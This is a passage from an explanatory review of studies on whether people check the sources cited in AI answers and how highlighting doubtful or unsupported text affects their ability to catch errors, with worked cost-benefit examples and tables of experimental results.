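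This information was always truthful and took one of three forms: a list of supporting passages, inline links from each statement to its source, or a note on how much of the topic the answer covered. When the model had written the weaker answer from memory, the workers read that it had no traceable origin or that no verifiable references supported it.

Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the added information and in 165 with it. In 69 comparisons they switched from the weaker answer to the better one. Inline links accounted for 27 of these switches, the list of passages for 23 and the note on coverage for 19. These differences are too small to rank the three forms, particularly as each was used with different questions.

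The overall improvement is large, but it comes from very few people. Six workers completed every task, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons. They also judged each pair immediately before and after seeing a statement that often spelled out what was wrong with one answer, so they could easily guess which choice the researchers hoped for.

Even so, the workers didn't choose the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others thought sources didn't matter for questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. The researchers also labeled answers "better" based on how they had produced them, not whether they were true, so a worker who trusted a correct answer from memory wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

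The added information was useful because it differed between the two answers. A rule requiring citations could have removed that difference, because the answer written from memory would have had links too. The workers would then have had to open the links to find out which answer to trust.

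## Whether readers check sources, and what makes checking easier

Opening a source takes time, and most answers are right, so a reader who ignores the links isn't necessarily careless. Easier checks should lead to more checking, and several research teams have tried to design them. Their designs save time, but people who check faster don't always catch more errors.

### When a check is worth the effort

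Checking an answer pays when

chance of error × chance that checking reveals it × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose someone reads, out of curiosity, that *Wonderwall Music* was a film soundtrack. Say the claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, and opening the source takes one minute and has a 40% chance of revealing an error if there is one. (In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question and rejected 37% of the wrong answers.) Checking is worthwhile only if believing an error would be worse for the reader than losing 1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25 minutes. A false belief about an old album does far less harm than that, so it makes sense to skip the check.

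Suppose a parent asks for the right dose of a painkiller for a small child. The answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong, and checking the package leaflet takes five minutes and would reveal an error 80% of the time. If a wrong dose leads to an average of one day in hospital, or 1,440 minutes, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,440 = about 58 minutes, more than ten times as long as it takes. These numbers are invented, but checking would still save time on average even if they changed quite a lot.

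If a quotation appears next to the soundtrack claim and takes five seconds to read, the loss needed to justify a check falls from 25 minutes to about 2 minutes. Without the quotation, if the system improves so that only 1% of such claims are wrong, the loss needed rises from 25 minutes to over four hours. If the source repeats the answer's mistake, even a quick check wastes time because it won't reveal the error.

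*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who hand tasks to an AI, also includes the work of correcting errors. Someone who finds an error has to redo the task, so the benefit of finding it is the loss avoided minus that work. In the model, more checking effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, so a glance at a quotation may be worthwhile even when reading the whole page isn't.

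People do seem to weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people over-relied on AI less when a bonus made correct decisions more valuable, and more when the AI's explanations were harder to understand. Participants also gave up some of their pay to use an AI with clearer explanations. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice.

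Readers have to guess how likely an answer is to be wrong, and a citation can change that guess. It makes the answer easier to check, but if it also makes the answer look more reliable, readers will see less need to check it.

### Evidence that settles the question

An easy check is useful only if the evidence can show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its conclusion, for example by listing the factors that influenced it most.

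In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, which a person could confirm only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. If it does, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way through.

Highlighting a passage in a source makes an AI's answer easier to check when the passage is enough to verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, readers can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise in the opening lines, readers still have to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

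Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone. In five, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. The other three are unclear, because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available, which makes it easier to find such a clear pattern.

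By this argument, a citation is most useful for a claim that one passage can confirm, such as a release date. It is less useful for the claim that *Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's *first* solo album, because a page about one album can't rule out an earlier one unless it says outright that this was the first. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a maze with three exits. To show which exit is closest, the AI would have to draw the shortest path to each one, not only to the one it recommends. Claims that something doesn't exist, such as Google's answer that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into a hall of fame, are even harder to confirm.

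When checking is easy and reliable, even a poor AI can help. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly gets advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the advice is right, and otherwise works alone, their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's advice is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong, yet most experiments would count this as over-reliance. Skipping a check that isn't worth the effort is likewise sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong, so some of the over-reliance in these studies may be reasonable.

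### How often people check

People rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

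The true rate for cited sources may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, and they collected those links in April, after the browsing took place. The Washington University audit found that Google rarely cites exactly the same pages twice, so the researchers probably missed some clicks.

People also check little when their task is to judge the answers. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, in versions from mid-2025. They asked the students to evaluate the accuracy of each answer but didn't mention the references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. (The rates in the experiments by Ding and colleagues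 and by Kim and colleagues were similar, at 10% for hovering and 26% for clicking.)

The students' average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, even some with poor references. Ouyang and Narechania see this as a possible "trust gap", but they don't report how many of the accepted answers were wrong, so the satisfaction may have been deserved. The study also had only twelve students, who had nothing at stake, so its results may not apply to other readers.

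Surveys give much higher figures. Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative UK sample for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). In the association's own account, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. The Brussels Times later reported that 26% of users click on links to verify the information, but Reeves gives the figure as what people said they would do, not what they did or why.

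Publishers also have an interest here, because they lose visitors when readers stay with the AI's answer. The AOP's announcement, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), calls on technology companies to act. That interest may have influenced which figures the association stressed, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The survey suggests that people rely on a source's reputation instead of checking it. About a third said they felt no need to click if they completely trusted the cited source, and about as many said the same if they completely distrusted it. Reputation is a poor substitute for checking, because the Washington University audit found that a site's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim.

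Independent surveys also find that many people say they click. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, a third said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. For *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets about clicking through. Of all respondents, 9% used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is roughly four in ten of the chatbot users. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. The institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds best. The gap between a third and Pew's 1% is too large to be explained only by differences in who was studied.

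People also vary widely in how often they check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified AI answers, 51% selectively and 11% never. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error, similar to the rule above.

When researchers recorded what people did, they found less of this selectivity. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. A browser extension recorded which other sites they visited. Some people checked outside sources for every question, and others never did. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on the chatbot's answer. Some of those who always checked wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

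The study's design may have encouraged these fixed habits. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they got it right, so they had no financial reason to check some answers and skip others. Those who consulted another AI to check answers tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

### Bringing the source closer

If readers won't open a source, a designer can show part of it in the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* cites earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence built into the answer, for example behind a dropdown button, than with links to other sites.

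*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four layouts for sources in a chatbot's answers. In the experiment, 394 people used a chatbot to research a contested issue, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Each layout offered the same details about a source: its title, its website and a short extract. A fifth group saw no sources.

| Where the source details appeared | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
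|---|---|---|
| In a list that opened on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| In a card that appeared when the cursor was over the citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| In a visible list below the answer | 26.7 | under 0.85 |
| In a sidebar, level with the citation | 24.0 | under 0.85 |

People hovered far more when the details were always visible, but they hardly ever opened the source. Some of the hovering may have been accidental, because visible cards take up a lot of the screen. Clicks were rarest with the pop-up card, perhaps because the extract told people enough. That would help readers if the extract contained the evidence, but it would hurt them if the extract only made the source look relevant.

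The layouts had little effect on how credible people found the chatbot. When answers had few citations, people who saw the visible list or the sidebar said they had learned less than people who saw no sources. He and Liu estimate that this gap disappeared at around 25 citations. People's agreement with the position they were researching also shifted more with the sidebar. He and Liu didn't test whether anyone noticed an error, so a layout that makes evidence more visible may make an answer more persuasive without helping readers catch mistakes.

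In a second experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people had to cite at least four sources in their essays. The pop-up cards made it easy to check a source without losing one's place. When answers had many citations, an automated grader gave essays by people with the sidebar higher scores for critical thinking. The best layout may therefore depend on whether someone wants to confirm one fact or compare many sources.

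A link can also lead straight to the relevant words. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* with 26 creative professionals developing climate stories with an AI. Each person worked for 20 minutes with ordinary numbered citations, which opened the source document, and 20 minutes with a version that also underlined the AI's quotations. Clicking a quotation opened the document at that passage. The underline was green if software found a close match in the source, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one.

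Hovers rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, partly because the software could record them in more places. The ordinary version showed quotations as plain text, so hovers over them weren't recorded. The new version underlined the quotations, and 95% of its hovers were on those underlines. Only about one hover per person was on a numbered citation, fewer than in the ordinary version.

The colours seem to have directed attention, since people who hovered over both kinds of citation marker hovered almost four times as often over each red underline as over each green one. They also made more visits of under 30 seconds to the sources (1.3 per person instead of 0.4), which is consistent with the links saving them from searching. Total source views rose from 1.8 to 2.6, but this could easily be chance.

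Average trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. Xu, Zhao and colleagues examined all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and found that 79 were wrong, mostly invented or credited to the wrong source. They didn't examine the other 1,256, or measure whether people removed the bad quotations from their scripts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra trust was justified, or whether it came from the colours or the direct links.

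### Quicker checks and missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether easier checks are also good checks. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article described a study in Scotland, but the planted wrong answer placed it in Alberta, Canada.

One group had the whole article to check against. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. All three groups were about equally accurate overall, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but they made different mistakes. Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and the overall share of answers accepted, from which one can work out separate rates for right and wrong answers. If *r* is the share of right answers accepted and *w* the share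 of wrong ones, then

share accepted = 0.7 × *r* + 0.3 × *w*

accuracy = 0.7 × *r* + 0.3 × (1 − *w*)

| What people could check against | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Model-written explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |

(The times cover only the answers that people judged correctly. The last three columns are approximate, because they assume that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong.)

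The groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they differed in how readily they accepted an answer. The explanations made people accept almost everything, while the paragraphs made them slightly suspicious, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence. The paragraphs mainly saved time. People needed about a quarter less time than with the whole article and judged the answers almost as well.

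The saving was less clear for answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal. For these answers, people given the whole article were more accurate than people given explanations. They were also more accurate than people given paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. For short facts such as a location, the type of evidence made no clear difference to accuracy.

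The explanations were biased because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its output sometimes included objections. A model instructed to give arguments for and against each answer might mislead people less. But the bias wouldn't always lower the share of correct decisions. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have decided correctly 92% of the time, compared with 89% for those with the whole article and 84% for those with the paragraphs. The group with explanations would still have accepted 60% of the wrong answers, which would outweigh the higher accuracy if those errors were serious.

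These results also apply only to people who check sources. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the material, so they measured how well people used the evidence but not how many would have checked it.

Highlights that link parts of a text can have the same effect as a one-sided explanation. Nguyen and colleagues tested their coloured highlights, which link the facts in a question to the matching words in an answer. They gave 63 students arithmetic and reading problems with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each.

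Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds without them. They recognised 84% of the right answers, compared with 79%, but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. Overall, they were, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (their d-prime was about 1.1, compared with 1.4). Scores varied widely between students. If the two groups were about the same size, the higher score on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the lower score on wrong answers probably isn't.

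One explanation, based on Fok and Weld's argument, is that the highlights show which facts from the question the model used, but not whether it reasoned correctly with them. For example, an answer can show every number the model took from the question in matching colours, even when the model added numbers it should have multiplied.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are right more often than wrong, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on real sets of problems. By their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, students would decide correctly about 82% of the time with highlights and 78% without. But they would be correct 90% of the time if they accepted every answer, so they would have no reason to check, with or without highlights, unless missed errors were especially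 harmful.

### Choosing which claims to check

Checking is also more worthwhile when readers focus on the claims most likely to be wrong. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer. For each part, the tool describes what might be wrong, such as a confusion between two locations, and suggests how to find out.

In a test of U-Lens, 18 people had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check exactly five items. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same detector for single claims, but U-Lens also looked for statements that conflicted with each other.

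With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. The ranking thus raised the share of checked claims that contained an error from about 65% to 97%.

Participants were not clearly better at judging the items they checked when they used U-Lens. They judged 72.5% of these items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly every item they checked with U-Lens contained an error, and they misjudged about a quarter of those errors even with a source available.

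The low number of wasted checks also depends on the texts. They came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the researchers left out those that were nearly free of errors. If a text contained only one error, at least four of the five checks would find nothing, however good the ranking was.

Six participants worried that the ranking broke up their reading or drew attention from the rest of the text. One said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the tool had missed. Everyone had to use all five checks, so the experiment can't show whether a ranked list would persuade people to open sources if they normally open none.

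## What highlighting doubtful text does to error detection

Highlighting doubtful text doubled the share of correct decisions in one experiment. In others, it made people warier of both right and wrong advice, or made them accept more of both. Most of these experiments highlighted text based on the model's uncertainty about its own words, not on a comparison with retrieved sources, so their results apply more to uncertainty detectors than to support detectors.

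### Choosing between two cars

The clearest success for highlighting came in a car-shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs. The better choice was the SUV with more cargo space relative to its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people each compared five pairs of cars. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in text without links. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This error made the 4Runner seem to have less cargo space than the other car, when it actually had more.

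On the first four pairs of cars, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and people with the AI tool took about half as long. On the last pair, 93% of those with ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. The AI tool gave 27 people wrong figures, and all of them missed the mistake and chose the wrong car. The other 24 got the right figures and chose correctly. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

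In the second experiment, all 120 people used an AI tool, and the researchers varied how its answers were coloured. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third also saw the more probable measurements in green. Everyone compared two easy pairs of cars and then the 4Runner pair.

| What people saw | Right choice on the hard pair | Rated reliability (1 to 5) |
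|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red for improbable numbers | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

Both gains over plain text are unlikely to be due to chance, although each amounts to only about a dozen people. The two coloured versions differ by about two people, so there is no good evidence that the green helped. All three groups did about equally well on the easy pairs.

The red numbers helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. In the groups with colours, 31 people began the hard task by asking for the whole comparison at once, and they made 15 meaningful follow-up queries. On the easy task before it, 24 people began the same way and made 5. Among the 19 people with plain text who began both tasks this way, only 2 ever followed up, and all 19 got the hard task wrong. People could benefit from the colours without knowing the right figure, because the colours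 showed them which number to ask about again.

The experiment made asking again more useful than it would normally be. Spatharioti and colleagues put the cars' true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every query except the first one on the hard task. Red therefore appeared mostly on figures that were likely to be wrong, and anyone who asked again got accurate information. In ordinary use, a model may repeat its mistake, or give a wrong number with high confidence and so leave it unmarked. It would also mark some correct numbers in red, and the experiment can't show how people would react to many false alarms.

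The researchers went back to GPT-3, an older model, because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. The tool also retrieved no documents, so participants had no source to open when they saw text marked in red. Those who saw colours were more likely to complain about the lack of sources. Participants did three short tasks with one planted error, which gave them little time to tire of the marks.

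### Logic questions and jars of beans

In another experiment, people could not follow up on a mark. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people in the US to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in jars shown in two photographs. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, earning a small bonus for correct answers. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

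One group got plain advice, and each of the others got one of three changes to it:

- **Highlighting.** Words that the model had given a probability below about 37% were red, and those below about 61% were pink.
- **Disclaimer.** A sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out.

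Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. In the table, over-reliance is the share of unhelpful advice that people adopted, and under-reliance is the share of helpful advice that they didn't adopt. In the bean task, a person counts as adopting the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

| Version | Over-reliance, logic | Under-reliance, logic | Over-reliance, beans | Under-reliance, beans |
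|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points and raised under-reliance by 14. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise could be. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that highlighting made people less willing to take advice but hardly better at telling good advice from bad, with a d-prime of about 0.3 for plain advice and 0.4 with highlighting.

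Whether highlighting doubtful text helps depends on how often the advice is right. When the advice was right in half of disagreements, people made the correct decision in 55% of them with plain advice and 57% with highlighting. If the advice had been right in 80% of disagreements and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct in 62% with plain advice and 54% with highlighting. Highlighting leads to more correct decisions only if the advice is right in less than about 56% of disagreements.

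The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, with a d-prime of about 0.7. This is odd, because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show which was which. The disclaimer may have made people think harder. The result may also be luck, because Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of their combined measure of appropriate reliance across the two tasks, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

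With the beans, highlighting made little difference by the halfway standard, but fewer people adopted the advice completely. Full adoption fell from 47% to 30% for helpful advice and from 32% to about 23% for unhelpful advice. People seem to have moved towards the model's number without fully accepting it.

People also rated their confidence before and after reading the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones. When Bo and colleagues analysed each group separately, this difference was statistically significant only in the highlighting group. Perhaps people used the colours to justify whatever they decided, for example by rejecting a sound argument because it contained red words. In the disclaimer group, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

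Highlighting was also the only change that significantly lowered all three final ratings people gave the advice: its accuracy, its helpfulness and how confident it had made them. Highlighted advice took longer to read than plain advice.

Two features of the experiment probably worked against the highlighting. Low token probabilities are a poor guide to errors in logic, because a faulty argument can consist entirely of predictable words. Participants also couldn't ask the model further questions, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so someone who saw a red word could only reread the argument or trust it less.

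### Marking the text that needs changing

The signal used to choose which text to highlight matters even when the amount of highlighted text stays the same. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers. Each had up to ten minutes per program to fix three short, faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model.

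Each programmer worked once without marks, once with marks on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and once with marks on tokens that probably needed editing. To identify the tokens that probably needed editing, the researchers first had other programmers repair the same code, then marked every token that at least four out of six had changed. The two methods marked almost the same total number of characters, 205 and 203.

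One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The edit marks covered only that zero. The probability marks fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the code could have continued in several ways. A programmer who takes these marks as warnings looks for mistakes in correct code.

| | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
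|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens that people changed | n/a | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed by people who saw no marks | n/a | 23% | 47% |
| Rated usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People finished faster with edit marks than with probability marks. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, and the time saved compared with no marks is of borderline statistical significance. The clearest result is that an edit mark raised the chance that people would change a token by about 18 percentage points, while a probability mark raised it by only 3. Programmers evidently judged the marked code for themselves and left most of it alone when it was correct. One said there were so many probability marks that they became noise and were ignored.

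These edit marks were close to an answer key, since six people had already repaired the same programs. A product would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of programmers' past edits. The experiment therefore shows that marking what the reader needs to change is useful, but not that such marks are available for new code.

Even the edit marks got only a neutral rating. Some programmers didn't know whether to delete the marked text, change it or add something. The marks could also have encouraged people to stop too early. In the base 7 task, deleting the marked zero was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed on one unusual input. Three of nine people with edit marks left that error in, compared with two of eleven without marks, but this is too few people to tell whether the marks made a difference.

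In an AI answer, the equivalent of an edit mark would be a highlight on a claim that a well-informed reader would correct. Highlighting unsupported claims probably comes closer to this than highlighting low-probability tokens, because it at least involves checking claims against evidence. But it can also flag true claims, such as the unsupported one about Harrison's film soundtrack.

### When professionals made the marks

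Better marks may still help less than expected. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied professional translators who corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Of the project's 42 translators, 24 took part in the main test, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. They worked without marks or with one of three kinds: those from a trained error detector, those based on the translation model's uncertainty, or those on text that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

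The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers and reversed negations. Translators who saw marks corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those who did not. The marks made by professionals were only modestly better than the automatic ones, and no kind of mark made translators consistently faster.

Italian translators who saw marks changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw marks changed about a third less than those who didn't. Some of the extra Italian edits came from the marks. Translators changed 25% to 28% of the text that the automatic methods had marked, while those who saw no marks changed only 11% to 14% of the same text. The extra edits could include real corrections and unnecessary changes. With only three translators per version in each language, personal habits may explain part of the difference between the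 languages, though Sarti and colleagues report that it was consistent across people and suspect that culture plays a role.

Most of the translators said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, despite the gains on the planted errors. One called the marks "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others stopped relying on them after noticing unmarked errors and went back to checking every sentence, so the marks saved them little effort.

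### Medical answers with links

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested the setup closest to a search assistant among these experiments. Its 192 participants, nearly all with a university degree, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a GPT-4o-mini response that included links, and half of the responses were wrong. Participants could open the links or use a built-in Google search before deciding.

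One group saw every word shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities. They could hover over a word to see its exact probability and set a threshold to hide the lighter shading.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The shading increased acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. By these figures, d-prime went from 0.9 to 1.0, and Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant change in how strongly acceptance depended on whether the answer was right. On the logic questions, people had instead shifted towards rejecting advice, and they had similarly not improved at telling right advice from wrong.

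Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassured people about particular parts of the text. The model may have been confident in many of its wrong statements, and readers could have taken pale text as a sign that it was sound. The researchers didn't correct the scores for overconfidence because they wanted to test the kind of signal that current systems provide. Some people said that a lot of red made them want to double-check, but others found it distracting, and the shading had no significant effect on how often people opened links or searched the web.

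Another group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score. They opened links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% without any scores, and also searched the web less. They didn't agree with the model more often, but seem to have used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. Their accuracy was about the same as everyone else's, perhaps because outside checks didn't help much with such hard questions. One person who reported careful web searches still got only half the answers right.

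### False marks and the chance to check

A simple model shows why the ability to check matters so much. Suppose a reader accepts every unmarked claim and rejects a share *r* of the marked ones without checking them. If the detector marks a share *h* of wrong claims and a share *f* of right ones, then

right claims accepted = 1 − *f* × *r*

wrong claims accepted = 1 − *h* × *r*

difference = (*h* − *f*) × *r*

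The difference is zero if the detector marks right and wrong claims equally often, however strongly the reader reacts, or if the reader ignores the marks. The product *f* × *r* is the under-reliance that false marks cause, and it is greater for a more cautious reader.

Suppose 90 of 100 claims are right, and a detector highlights 60% of the wrong claims and 20% of the right ones. It highlights 6 wrong claims and 18 right ones. A reader who rejects half of each group avoids 3 wrong claims but loses 9 right ones, and so judges 84 of the 100 claims correctly. A reader who accepted every claim would judge 90 correctly.

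Now suppose the reader checks every marked claim and judges 90% of them correctly. This reader rejects about 5 wrong claims and about 2 right ones, and makes nearly 94 good decisions. Doing so takes 24 checks, 18 of them on claims that were correct. A false mark mostly wastes time when readers can check the claim, but makes them lose correct information when they can't.

The experiments broadly fit this model.

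| Experiment | Where the marks fell | What people could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Mostly on errors, by arrangement | Ask again and get the right figure | Many more correct choices |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, likely edits | Mostly on errors | Run and rewrite the code | Faster work than with probability marks |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, improbable tokens | Often on correct code | Run and rewrite the code | No clear benefit |
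| Sarti and colleagues | On a mixture of errors and good text | Compare with the original text | More serious errors corrected |
| Bo and colleagues | On improbable words | Little except accept or reject | Less reliance, with little gain in discrimination |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | On improbable words | Open links or search, with difficulty | More acceptance of right and wrong answers |

The match between the model and the experiments is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in task, participants and design. None of them varied the accuracy of the marks separately from the ease of checking. The medical experiment also departs from the model, in which marks can only lower acceptance. The unmarked text in that experiment may have affected participants more than the marks did, by reassuring them. The students in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues may have been similarly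 reassured, since they missed more wrong answers when coloured highlights linked the answer to the question.

Frequent false marks can also teach people to ignore later ones, which Bo and colleagues describe as alarm fatigue. In the model, *r* shrinks, which reduces under-reliance but also removes the benefit of the correct marks. Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting this. People made three decisions with the car tool and eight in the medical experiment, whereas the translators' main task was spread over two weeks, long enough for some to give up on the marks.

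### Marks for text without support

Few experiments have tested marks that show which parts of an answer lack support in retrieved documents. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors, and only three tested any form of highlighting. They also doubt that an organisation would readily show, word by word, where its own system lacks confidence.

Some experiments have used marks based on sources, but they can't show whether the marks helped people catch errors. Do and colleagues collected only ratings; Xu, Zhao and colleagues didn't count how many bad quotations people removed; and Mei, Liu and colleagues had no group without marks.

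Work on detectors continues without this evidence. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a detector that found 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported according to human annotations. The researchers used it to select claims for repair, not to highlight them, and say their results can't show whether any version of the answers is better for readers. Łajewska and Balog note that earlier work on trustworthy retrieval-augmented answers mostly examined grounding and correctness rather than users' trust.

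Support marks might work better than probability marks because they can flag errors that the model makes confidently. When a marked claim contradicts its source, the reader can also compare it with the relevant passage. But if the retrieved documents don't mention the claim, opening them won't help the reader check it. The reader then has to search elsewhere, or just accept or reject the claim, like the people with the logic questions.

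Marking unsupported text can also cause under-reliance even when the detector makes no mistakes. In the Oumi test of Google's AI Overviews, a perfect detector would have marked unsupported text in 57% of the overviews that answered the question correctly. A reader who distrusted every overview with a mark would have rejected most of the correct answers.

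## What to mark, and whether to remove it instead

When a detector flags part of an answer as possibly unsupported, the designer has options besides colouring that part. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) illustrates some of the options with one line from a biography. In the table below, the detector has flagged the claim that the man moved to Paris in 1950, but not the claim that he studied architecture. Bold type stands for a coloured background.

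| Option | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| Mark doubtful text | He studied architecture **before moving to Paris in 1950** |
| Mark reliable text | **He studied architecture** before moving to Paris in 1950 |
| Colour everything on a scale | **He studied architecture** (green) **before moving to Paris in 1950** (red) |
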